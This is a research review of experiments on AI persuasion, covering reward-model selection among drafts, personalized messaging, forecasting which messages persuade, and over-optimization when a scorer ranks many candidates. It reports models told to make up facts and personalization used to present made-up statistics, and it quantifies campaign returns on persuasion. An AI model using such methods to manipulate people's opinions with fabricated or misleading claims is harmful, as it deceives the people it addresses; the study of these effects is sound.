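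In the second US experiment, run in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. In percentage terms, which are easier to compare across the two sets of experiments, choosing the more persuasive model increased the effect by more than 50%, while selection made the commercial models in the UK about 6% more persuasive.

In their US experiments, Chen and colleagues used the same factual prompt as the UK researchers and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In November, the factual prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment.

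The US test covered only two issues, compared with roughly 700 policies in the UK, but the drop for GPT-5 is too large to ignore. The 2.29-point gain from the factual prompt is therefore best read as an average for the models in the UK experiments. An operator who used that prompt with GPT-5 without testing it could have lost much more persuasiveness than selection would be likely to recover.

The newest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the researchers who built the UK scorer. The paper compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, every model received the factual prompt, and none used a scorer.

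In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to a non-political chat. Debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. After coaching that included practice against the AI, they moved it by 9.7 points. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

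The 2026 experiments show that a model can beat expert human persuaders by a wide margin without any selection. The models' 13.9 points are also higher than the 12.74 that the best model reached with selection in the 2025 experiments, but this does not mean that newer models have made selection unnecessary. The 2025 figure averages over eight prompts, some of them poor, while the 2026 models all used the factual prompt. The 2026 experiments also covered only ten policies, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well.

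One of the 2026 experiments also found that models were 4.2 points less persuasive when they had to write like the debaters, in messages of about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half. Writing long replies quickly therefore added more than six times as much persuasiveness as selection did for commercial models in 2025, and it requires no extra equipment.

### What a small gain could be worth

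A gain of 0.63 points from selection is small for one reader, but it could matter to a campaign that reaches many. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about personalization, whose average effect was similarly small. If about 1% of readers are at each point on the scale near the midpoint, moving everyone by 0.63 points would shift about 6,300 people in every million from opposing a policy to supporting it. By the same calculation, the conversation without selection would already have shifted about 98,000.

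Whether the extra 6,300 are worth the expense depends on what limits the campaign. Total opinion change equals the number of conversations times the average effect, so making each conversation 6% more persuasive is worth about as much as holding 6% more conversations. If each conversation costs £2, including the cost of finding a willing voter, selection pays for itself when the extra drafts and scoring cost less than about 13 pence per conversation. A campaign that has already reached everyone it can has no other use for the money and might accept a higher cost. But in discussing their 2026 results, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Most campaigns probably have more to gain from finding more readers.

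A better scorer might also achieve more than 0.63 points. The scorer in the UK experiments was trained on conversations with Llama and Qwen models and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rated replies from GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which were not in its training data. Some of these models were more persuasive than any it was trained on.

The scorer's unfamiliarity with some models does not convincingly explain the small gains on its own. The scorer was trained on more conversations with the August version of GPT-4o than with any other model, yet that version gained only about 0.2 points across the two studies, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.9. The unfamiliar GPT-4.5 and March GPT-4o appeared to gain more. A scorer built from a stronger model might detect differences between good replies that this one missed, but the researchers did not test one.

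The conversations needed to train such a scorer already exist. The 2026 experiments produced thousands of transcripts of recent models arguing with people whose opinions the researchers measured before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts and are withholding the rest under UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

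No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested selection on a model released that year. The closest recent study, by Dalmiere and colleagues, varied the training of a small Llama model but did not test selection. A test on current models would need roughly 9,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.63 points, if opinions vary as much as they did in the 2025 experiments. That is about as many conversations in total as in the four 2026 experiments combined.

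## The case that the gain comes from tailoring messages to the person

Selection might add little to commercial models' persuasiveness because their drafts differ mainly in which readers they persuade. Suppose a chatbot drafts one reply about household bills and another about energy independence. The first would move half of all readers by 4 points, the second would move the other half by 4 points, and neither would affect anyone else. Both drafts have an average effect of 2 points, so choosing between them gains nothing without information about the reader. Using that information to give each reader the right draft would raise the average effect to 4 points.

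The reader's details can go to the model that writes the drafts (*personalized writing*) or to the scorer (*personalized selection*). Most experiments on tailoring test personalized writing without selection (the personalized arm of the Reddit experiment is an exception). These experiments bear on selection only indirectly, by showing whether readers differ enough in what persuades them for the details to matter.

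The earlier formula shows how much readers would have to differ. A draft's effect on one reader is its average effect on everyone plus an extra amount, positive or negative, that depends on how well it fits that reader. Suppose these two parts vary independently among the drafts, with standard deviations a for the average effect and f for the fit. For a perfect scorer,

gain without the reader's details = a × m(k)

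gain with the reader's details = √(a² + f²) × m(k)

With twelve drafts and a = 1 point, the gain without personal details is 1.6 points. Using the details raises the gain to 2.3 points if f is also 1 point, but only to 1.8 if f is half a point. Personal details therefore add a lot only if fit varies among the drafts about as much as average persuasiveness does.

### Evidence that tailored messages persuade better

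The best-known evidence for tailoring is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports four studies with 1,788 people. ChatGPT wrote messages about products, health and politics to suit particular psychological profiles, such as high extraversion or high openness (roughly, curiosity and a liking for new ideas). The researchers compared these with generic messages and with messages that didn't match the reader's profile. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that the matched messages were generally more persuasive, most clearly for openness and extraversion.

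However, the main outcome was how persuasive readers rated the messages. A reader can rate a message highly because it expresses their existing opinion well. Some of the studies also asked how much people would pay or donate. Matching sometimes raised these amounts, but Noels and colleagues describe those effects as smaller and less consistent than the effects on ratings.

Research on personality-matched political advertisements has the same limitation. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small but consistent advantage for matched ads across four studies. They estimated that, for every 100,000 people who saw an ad, matching its style to their personality would persuade an extra 2,490. "Persuade" here means that a person's rating of the ad crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is a much smaller change than switching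 their vote. In three further studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), targeted ads kept an advantage even when people saw pop-up warnings.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 and gave their opinions before and after. Some opponents, human or AI, received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate. If the chance were otherwise 50%, that would raise it to 64%.

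The 81.2% figure is relative to people who debated a human without personal data, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Only the second effect is about tailoring. Noels and colleagues report that the data significantly improved GPT-4's success and that GPT-4 without them was about as persuasive as a human, which suggests that the data mattered. They also report that human debaters gained nothing from the same data. The study is good evidence that a model can use personal data in a debate, but the 81.2% overstates how much the data add.

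Another frequently cited result also lacks a comparison group that isolates tailoring. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 discuss people's own conspiracy beliefs with them, which reduced those beliefs by about 21%. Every persuasive conversation addressed the participant's stated reasons, and the control conversations were about something unrelated. The 21% is therefore the effect of the whole conversation, and the study doesn't show how much of it came from tailoring.

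A more recent paper on commercial advertising gives mixed results. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone ads for people high in openness or in neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and negative emotion). The paper appeared in December 2025, but this part dates from 2024. Each of 400 participants rated one ad, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while other people gave it 3.71. They also reported more interest in buying the phone. People high in neuroticism gave the neuroticism ad slightly lower ratings than other people did, though the differences could easily be chance.

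Even the openness result is weak evidence for tailoring, because it compares two kinds of people reading the same ad. People high in openness may simply like ads for new phones. The openness ads may also have been better in general, since 58% of participants picked one of the two as their favourite of all four ads. The study had no generic ad for comparison, which could have settled whether tailoring helped.

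In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues dropped tailoring and showed 800 people pairs of ads built on general principles such as authority or scarcity. Participants preferred the AI's ad 59% of the time. These ads came from much newer models and included images, so the stronger result isn't evidence against tailoring. One of the researchers had also picked each AI ad by eye from the output of three models, which gave the AI the benefit of human selection.

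### Tests against a good generic message

The case for tailoring weakens when the alternative is a good message written for everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a website that inserted up to nine details about each participant into GPT-4's instructions and produced a message for that person on the spot. The preregistered experiment had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues.

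Participants read a message tailored to their true personal details, one tailored to false details, or a generic message that GPT-4 had written to be as good as possible. A control group read no persuasive message. All three kinds of message moved opinion, but the accurately targeted ones had no overall advantage over the generic one. The false-details group was useful because asking for a tailored message might change the writing in ways unrelated to the reader.

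Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result on immigration and education. Their AI messages mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customized messages did better than a single generic one. In another test, during the Polish presidential election, Lin and colleagues removed personalization from AI conversations and found broad arguments just as effective, according to the survey by Noels and colleagues.

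Personalization can also add nothing or make messages less persuasive. In debates that Timm and colleagues ran, personalization alone could do worse than a simple baseline, and it became highly effective only when the AI used it to decide how to present made-up statistics. Doudkin and colleagues first tested personalized environmental chatbots on simulated users, and the results predicted a large benefit. But real participants changed their behaviour no more with personalization than without it. An operator who tuned a personalized system on simulated readers could therefore badly overestimate its effect on real ones.

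Noels and colleagues argue that such results reflect current methods more than tailoring itself. A personalized system can always ignore the personal data and send the generic message, so the best possible personalized system can't be worse than the best generic one. That is true of an ideal system, but a real model has to guess how a 60-year-old Conservative, for example, will respond, and if it guesses badly it may replace a strong argument with a weaker one. This is a reason to measure how readers respond rather than rely on the model's guesses, and personalized selection is a way to do that.

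### Matching existing messages to people

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied an earlier form of personalized selection, using human-made ads. Several of the researchers later worked on the UK experiments. They first ran an experiment with more than 23,000 Americans, as MIT News describes in *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Some of the video ads supported a bill on US citizenship, and others concerned universal basic income. Each participant saw one ad or, in the control group, only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best for which kind of person.

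In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw an ad chosen at random, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model predicted would work best for someone like them. A control group again saw only the basic information. Unlike most studies, this design measures two gains separately. The difference between the random ad and the best overall ad is the gain from selecting by average effect, and the difference between the best overall ad and the targeted ad is the gain from using personal details.

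Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more effective than sending everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved opinion by 3 points, the targeted ads would move it by about 5. Adding more characteristics, up to four, didn't increase the effect further. One likely reason is that each extra characteristic splits the first-phase sample into smaller groups, which makes the predictions for each group noisier.

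This is the best evidence that choosing a message for each reader can beat sending everyone the single best message. However, MIT News reports that the benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment built around a less common kind of campaign. The benefit may also not carry over to AI drafts. Campaign ads can differ completely in theme and intended audience, but twelve replies that one model writes to the same voter under the same instructions probably differ much less in whom they suit, so f would be smaller.

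Harukawa (2021) also trained a model to allocate political ads to individuals, but compared the result with a random ad. A gain over that baseline could come entirely from avoiding bad ads, without any use of personal details. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted the data from a microtargeting study and found that ads differed from each other far more than personalized ads differed from unpersonalized ones. In such a pool, a scorer could get most of the available gain by choosing the ads that work best on average.

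A UK experiment on climate policy found the reverse of Tappin's result. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) split messages into components, such as an emotional opening and policies for transport or housing. Participants repeatedly chose between two messages with randomly assembled components. The researchers used these choices to build one message from the most popular components and to train a model to assemble a different message for each person.

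In a separate sample, the broad message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. The individually assembled messages did worse overall and beat the broad one only among people who already favoured climate action. Although the model's predictions were little use for winning people over, they did contain some information about individuals, because messages it predicted a person would dislike reduced that person's support.

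The results may differ from Tappin's because the two models learned to predict different things. Tappin's model was trained on the opinions people reported after seeing an ad, while the climate model was trained on which message people preferred. People may prefer messages that fit what they already believe, which would explain why the messages it selected worked best on existing supporters. A reward model for persuasion is closer to Tappin's model because it predicts opinion change.

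### Personalized scoring in the UK experiments

The UK experiments tested personalized writing and personalized selection on a much larger scale. In Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the writing model the participant's initial opinion score and written reasons for it. In Studies 2 and 3, they added the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, and how confident they were and how much they cared about the issue. About half of the scorer's training conversations included personal details, so it could have learned to use them.

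Averaged over all three studies, personalization moved opinion by an additional 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, so the increase was about 5%. The estimate draws on roughly 92,000 conversations, half of them personalized, and there is little doubt the effect is real. But it was below 1 point in all eleven combinations of study, model type and training method. In Study 1, which had no scorer, the effect was close to zero on the ten YouGov issues and 0.62 points when GPT-4o argued about the other 697 issues.

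Studies 2 and 3 allow a comparison of the effect of personalization with and without the scorer. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Study | Models | Without scorer | With scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama, chat-tuned | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Llama, also fine-tuned to persuade | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| 2 | Commercial | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
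| 3 | Commercial | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

In Study 2, personalization seems to work only when the scorer is on. For the Llama models, both intervals with the scorer exclude zero, and both without it include zero. This pattern would fit the tailoring view if models are poor at using personal details in their writing but a trained scorer can identify which draft suits the reader.

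That pattern doesn't establish a difference, because two effects can be equal even if one's interval excludes zero and the other's includes it. In a direct comparison, personalization added about 0.8 points more with the scorer on than off for the two sets of Llama models combined (interval about −0.05 to 1.6), but 0.4 points less in Study 3 (−1.4 to 0.5). Combining all four rows gives a difference of 0.3 points (−0.3 to 0.9). The eleven separate estimates of personalization also vary about as much as we would expect by chance if the true effect were 0.43 points everywhere.

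There may still be a real difference between the open and commercial models. The Llama models' drafts may have varied more, which would give an informed scorer a wider range to choose from, while the commercial models may have used the details well enough when writing. But this explanation comes after the fact, and an equally plausible one could have explained the opposite result.

A single random assignment appears to have decided whether a conversation was personalized, so when the scorer was on, either both the writing model and the scorer received the person's details or neither did. The 0.89 and 0.94 points therefore measure the combined effect of personalized writing and personalized selection. If tailored drafts vary more than generic ones, even a scorer without the details might gain more from choosing among them. Separating the two effects would require one arm in which only the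 scorer had the details and another in which only the writing model did.

Another problem is that the chat-tuned row's figure without the scorer, judging by its sample size, includes about 2,800 people from a separate arm in which Llama-3.1-405B always used the information strategy. For about two-thirds of them, the model also had instructions to make up facts. The figure with the scorer includes no such group.

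The same results also roughly limit how much of the gain tailoring can explain. If personalization adds 0.8 points more with the scorer on, the scorer must also add 0.8 points more in personalized conversations. The average gain from selection on the Llama models was 2.32 points, so the gain would be about 2.7 points in personalized conversations and 1.9 points in the rest. Even at the upper end of the interval for the difference, selection would have added about 1.5 points without any personal details. Most of the gain on these open models therefore came from something other than personal details about the reader.

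A lack of personal details doesn't explain the small gain on commercial models either. If it did, selection should have worked much better in personalized conversations. In Study 3, selection added about 0.6 points in personalized conversations and 1.0 points in the others, a difference well within the range of chance.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Most of the studies that found a clear advantage for personality-matched messages asked readers to rate the messages, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and the UK team measured opinions on the issue and found little or no advantage over generic messages. Within one paper, Matz and colleagues also found smaller effects when the outcome was money rather than ratings. The main exceptions used different baselines, human debaters in Salvi's study and a fixed set of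 ads in Tappin's.

The kind of personal data probably matters too, though less than the contrast between personality and demographics might suggest. Knowing only a person's party was enough to give an advantage in Tappin's study, while knowing nine details gave GPT-4 no advantage in Hackenburg and Margetts's. A person's own reasons for an opinion seem the most useful to know, because the model can answer them directly, but people tend to state those reasons in conversation anyway.

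This makes an unpersonalized conversation a strong baseline. In the UK experiments, if a participant had just complained about cost, the writer and the scorer could take that into account without a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what the person says, and some from the amount of argument that fits into a conversation. If much of it comes from responding to the person, tailoring in the broad sense matters a good deal, even though a profile collected beforehand adds only 0.43 points.

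Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. If opinions varied as much as in the UK experiments, a study with 450 people in each of two groups would find a statistically significant benefit from personalization only if it estimated a gain of about 2 points or more, over four times the UK average. If journals and readers pay more attention to significant results, the best-known estimates will be too high. Detecting a true gain of 0.43 points 80% of the time would take about 19,000 people per group, and testing whether the scorer or the writer makes better use of personal details would take more.

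## How much candidate messages differ and how well they can be ranked

Personal details about the reader explain little of the gain in the UK experiments, so most of it must come from differences among the drafts that the scorer can detect without those details. In the earlier formula, s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects and r is the correlation between a draft's score and its true effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure r or s directly, but dividing their gains by m(k) gives an estimate of r × s.

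| Writing model | Candidates | Gain (points) | r × s | Rough 95% range for r × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Study 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, Study 2 | 12 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Commercial models, Study 2 | 12 | −0.1 | about 0 | −0.6 to 0.5 |
| Commercial models, Study 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

If Study 3 really used twelve candidates, as the supplement says, its product is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

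These figures are only a rough guide because they treat a whole conversation as a single choice, but the scorer chose a reply about five times per conversation. If the gains from those choices added up, the product for one turn would be about 0.4 points for the 8B model, 0.3 for the 405B model and less than 0.1 for the commercial models in Study 3. The gains probably overlap, which would make the true figures for one turn somewhat higher.

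Because r cannot exceed 1, s must be at least as large as the product. The 8B model's drafts therefore differed by the equivalent of at least 1.9 points, about a third of the model's average effect. For the commercial models in Study 3, the minimum is only 0.4 points, and their average effect is about 10 points.

There is no such upper limit. A product of 0.4 could mean that the drafts were nearly equal and the scorer ranked them well (s = 0.5, r = 0.8), or that the drafts differed a lot and the scorer ranked them only slightly better than chance (s = 4, r = 0.1). The sceptical view of selection holds only if something like the first case is true. In the second case, a better scorer could make even the strongest models much more persuasive.

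### How much the drafts differ

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. To measure how much the drafts differ, they report the standard deviation of the scorer's ratings, averaged for each writing model.

But this measures the spread of predicted effects, not true ones. A scorer trained to predict opinion change should give nearly the same score to every draft if it can't distinguish better drafts from worse ones. If its predictions are well calibrated, their standard deviation equals r × s, the same product as before. A narrow spread of scores could therefore mean that the drafts are about equally persuasive or that the scorer fails to detect their differences.

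The experiments contain no better measure. Participants saw only the winning draft at each turn, so it is unknown how much the eleven rejected drafts would have influenced them.

The commercial drafts may also vary more than the small gain suggests. When drafts become more alike, the differences between them shrink but the scorer's errors stay about the same size, so r falls along with s. If r was 0.5 for the 405B model, s was about 2.6 points. If the scorer's errors were equally large for the commercial models, their product of r and s, 0.4, would imply an s of about 1.4 points and an r of about 0.3. The gain would then have fallen by about two-thirds, although the spread fell by a little under half.

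For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues analysed three sets of campaign ads, 617 ads in all. In each set, the standard deviation of the true effects was between about 40% and 60% of the average effect, so an ad 50% more persuasive than average was not unusual.

If replies from commercial models varied in the same proportion, s would be at least 4 points and r would be about 0.1 or less. The replies probably vary less than ads do, because different teams made the ads, for different candidates and on different themes, whereas one model wrote all the candidate replies under one set of instructions. In Study 3, the best and worst of the eight prompts differed by 6.3 points, so commercial models can write messages that differ widely in persuasiveness. Giving the same model the same prompt twelve times may be a poor way to get such different messages.

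Even the modest variation among ads was worth a lot to campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues simulated how a campaign should divide its media budget and found that spending more than 10% of it on testing ads could be best. This is because a test costs the same however many people later see the winning ad, so testing helps rich campaigns most. A persuasion scorer should also help them most, since it is expensive to train but can be used in any number of conversations.

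A campaign that sends everyone the same written message could test its drafts on people instead of using the scorer. Suppose it shows each of twelve drafts to 1,000 people, and opinions vary by about 15 points around their predicted values, as in the UK experiments. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ranking from the test would be almost perfect (r = 0.97), and choosing the draft that tested best would gain about 3.2 points. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, r would be about 0.7 and the gain about 0.6 points.

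The same test would measure s directly. If the true standard deviation were 0.5 points, a test with 12,000 readers would have only about a 60% chance of detecting any difference among the drafts, so researchers would need to repeat it on several issues. In a live conversation, each reply answers something that one person has just said, so researchers can't test drafts this way and a scorer has to predict their effect from the text.

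### How well people predict which message will persuade

People who write political messages for a living do not seem to be good at predicting which ones will persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations with the measured effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The practitioners did no better than members of the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

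This task, with 172 messages on 21 issues, or about eight per issue, is close to the problem a scorer faces. But it also includes differences between issues, so a forecaster can get credit for knowing which issues are easier to move opinion on. That would normally make the predictions look better, so the poor overall result is discouraging for anyone hoping to pick the best of twelve drafts by their own judgment.

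General theories of persuasion don't help much either. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that scholars and campaign staff believe to matter, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, a particular kind of messenger or the use of facts. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Features that predicted stronger effects in the 2018 races did not do so in the equivalent 2020 races. These results compare ads from different campaigns, so they are not a pure test of choosing among messages on one topic, but they suggest that a scorer trained on one election could be out of date by the next.

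Some of the features were also hard to recognize. The assistants agreed closely about the race and gender of an ad's main messenger, but hardly at all about how "pushy" the ad was (0.22 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement). If readers can't agree on whether a message is pushy, a campaign manager's sense that a draft is too pushy is unlikely to be a reliable guide to its effect.

Human selection can still make messages more persuasive when the drafts are rough enough. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with real foreign propaganda on the same topics. Among Americans who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's uncurated articles and 47.4% of those who read the originals. GPT-3's articles became more persuasive when a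 person edited the prompt, curated the output or did both, and under some conditions they matched the originals. Matching them would raise agreement by about 4 points over the uncurated articles.

This selection was within topics, which makes it more relevant than most forecasting studies. But the curator mainly checked whether each article made the intended claim, and some of GPT-3's articles were off topic. A curator can remove those by reading them, without being able to predict opinion change. Goldstein's result is therefore consistent with Broockman's, since people can recognize a failed draft but have trouble ranking several competent ones. It also fits the UK pattern, in which selection helped lightly trained Llama models much more than commercial ones.

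### How well language models predict it

At first sight, language models seem much better than people at forecasting experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how different people would respond to each experiment's materials, then calculated predicted effects from the simulated answers. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to the economist Bickley.

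Using 0.85 as r in the formula would be a mistake. The correlation covers effects from many experiments on different subjects, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from one that does almost nothing than to rank twelve reasonable replies to the same person. If GPT-4's errors were equally large in both tasks, but the replies' true effects varied only a tenth as much as the effects in the archive, the correlation among the replies would be about 0.16. If the true effects varied a fifth as much, it would be about 0.31.

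With r = 0.16 and s = 0.5, choosing the highest-scored of twelve messages would gain 0.13 points. A model could therefore be excellent at forecasting social science results and still be nearly useless for scoring candidate messages. To test a model's usefulness for scoring, researchers would have to calculate its accuracy separately within each set of messages on the same topic.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust simulated people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated responses as sometimes close to human behaviour but unreliable, and mainly studies ways to use model predictions other than as substitutes for human data. A campaign could likewise use a model to narrow many drafts to a few, then test those on people.

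More recent work simulates how a person's opinion changes during a conversation, which is closer to what the UK scorer had to predict. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people recruited through Prolific, who rated their agreement after every message. About half barely changed their opinions. The others changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then drifted partly back.

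That pattern makes replies harder to score. A reply can appear to work because it went to a persuadable person, and an early jump in agreement may not last until the end. The UK scorer avoided the second problem by predicting the final opinion rather than the change after the next message, but it was still trained on outcomes that depended heavily on the reader.

Moore and colleagues then compared several ways of simulating these people, using a separate language model to rate human likeness on a 100-point scale. Records of real people scored 80. A language model simply told to play the part behaved unlike the real participants and scored about 65. The researchers also built a simulator that keeps an explicit list of related beliefs and updates their probabilities after each argument, which scored 81.

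The choice of simulator also changed which commercial models looked most persuasive, and the simply prompted simulator was too easily swayed by a naive persuader. An operator who used that simulator to choose replies could send naive arguments that real people would ignore. But the experiment compares whole persuaders across conversations and does not test whether either simulator can rank several replies at the same point in one conversation. A simulator that produces human-looking conversations could still rank such replies poorly.

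In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a game from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in which a prosecutor reveals evidence to persuade the court. The simulated courts followed different mathematical rules for updating their beliefs. Some rules weighed evidence as probability theory requires, while others kept beliefs too close to the starting opinion or shifted them toward a preferred conclusion.

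Small models trained to persuade this mixed audience changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on perfectly rational courts. The advantage held even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, another language model. This suggests that a persuader trained on one kind of simulated listener can do worse with others. However, the experiment compared ways of training persuaders, not candidate messages on one topic, and because all the listeners were models, it does not show how well a real jury would respond.

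None of these studies provides the r in the formula, because the forecasting study mixes topics and the two simulation studies compare persuaders or training methods. The most direct evidence that a model can rank messages for the same occasion is still the gain from selection in the UK experiments, where r × s was clearly above zero for both Llama models.

### What more candidates add

An operator who can't improve the scorer or vary the drafts could write more drafts instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. For each turn, a debater wrote several arguments, and a language model prompted to predict the judge's preference chose one. Debaters won more often when there were more arguments to choose from.

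This experiment selected among messages on a single question, so it bears on how well a model can rank candidates. But models judged the debates used to measure win rates, and a model may be good at predicting another model's judgments. The debate win rate could also rise a lot while the average judge's belief hardly moved, because a slightly better argument can turn a narrow loss into a win. The experiment also used an earlier generation of models, whose drafts probably varied more than those of current models.

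The UK experiments provide little evidence on how much extra candidates help, because the researchers did not randomize the number of candidates. The two models in both Study 2 and Study 3 gained about 0.8 points more in Study 3, which may have used more candidates, but the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.5 to 2.1.

### When more candidates make the message worse

In the simple formula, extra candidates always help a little as long as r is positive, even though the winner's curse (the amount by which the top draft's predicted score is too high) gets worse. With r = 0.5 and s = 2, that error grows from 1.7 points for the best of two drafts to 7.5 for the best of a hundred, but the true gain still rises from 0.6 points to 2.5.

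This stops being true if the scorer's worst mistakes are on the drafts it rates highest. Suppose one draft in a hundred has a flaw that the scorer scores as a strength, perhaps a hectoring style that people dislike but that was too rare in the training data for the scorer to learn this. The scorer always ranks such a draft first, but the draft is 4 points less persuasive than an ordinary one. Among ordinary drafts, r is still 0.5 and s is still 2.

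| Drafts written | Chance that a flawed draft wins | Average gain over an ordinary draft (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 39% | −0.2 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.6 |

The gain peaks at about ten drafts. Beyond that, each extra draft is more likely to put a flawed draft on top than a better honest one, and with fifty drafts the operator would do better to send one at random than to send the top-ranked one. Machine-learning researchers call this over-optimization. The risk grows when the operator selects repeatedly. With twelve drafts at each of five turns, about 45% of conversations would include at least one flawed reply.

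Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as the number of candidates increases. It may keep rising, rise and then fall as in the table, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Therefore, if true quality starts to fall after rising, it will keep falling as more candidates are added.

The operator has to find the number of candidates at which true quality peaks, and can't do so from the scores alone, because the winning score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding this number, but it needs examples with both a score and a measurement of true quality. For persuasion, that means showing messages to people and recording how far their opinions move. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer form of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring draft but sometimes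 picks a lower-scoring one. In the example above, this would sometimes select an ordinary draft when a flawed one had the top score, but it would also sometimes pass over the best draft.

The UK scorer shows no sign of having passed this point with the Llama models, since selecting from twelve candidates clearly increased persuasion. The evidence is less clear for the commercial models. Over-optimization is one possible reason for their small gains, because the scorer was trained on little or none of the newest models' writing and might have overrated some of their replies. Testing the same model with two, four, twelve and fifty candidates would show whether it was the cause. A smaller number of candidates would then work better, whereas if the drafts were simply too uniform, the gain would be small but keep rising slowly as candidates were added.

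## What a persuasion scorer chooses, and how accurate it is

The UK scorer was trained to predict how far people's opinions would move, without any information about whether replies were true. It could therefore have made the Llama models more persuasive by choosing either better-informed replies or misleading ones. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in about 91,000 persuasive conversations and checked their accuracy, which provides some evidence about which it did.

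### How the researchers counted and checked claims

GPT-4o listed every checkable claim in each message the AI had sent, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. It had to word each claim so that it made sense alone, for example by naming the country and the date. GPT-4o with web search then rated each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold.

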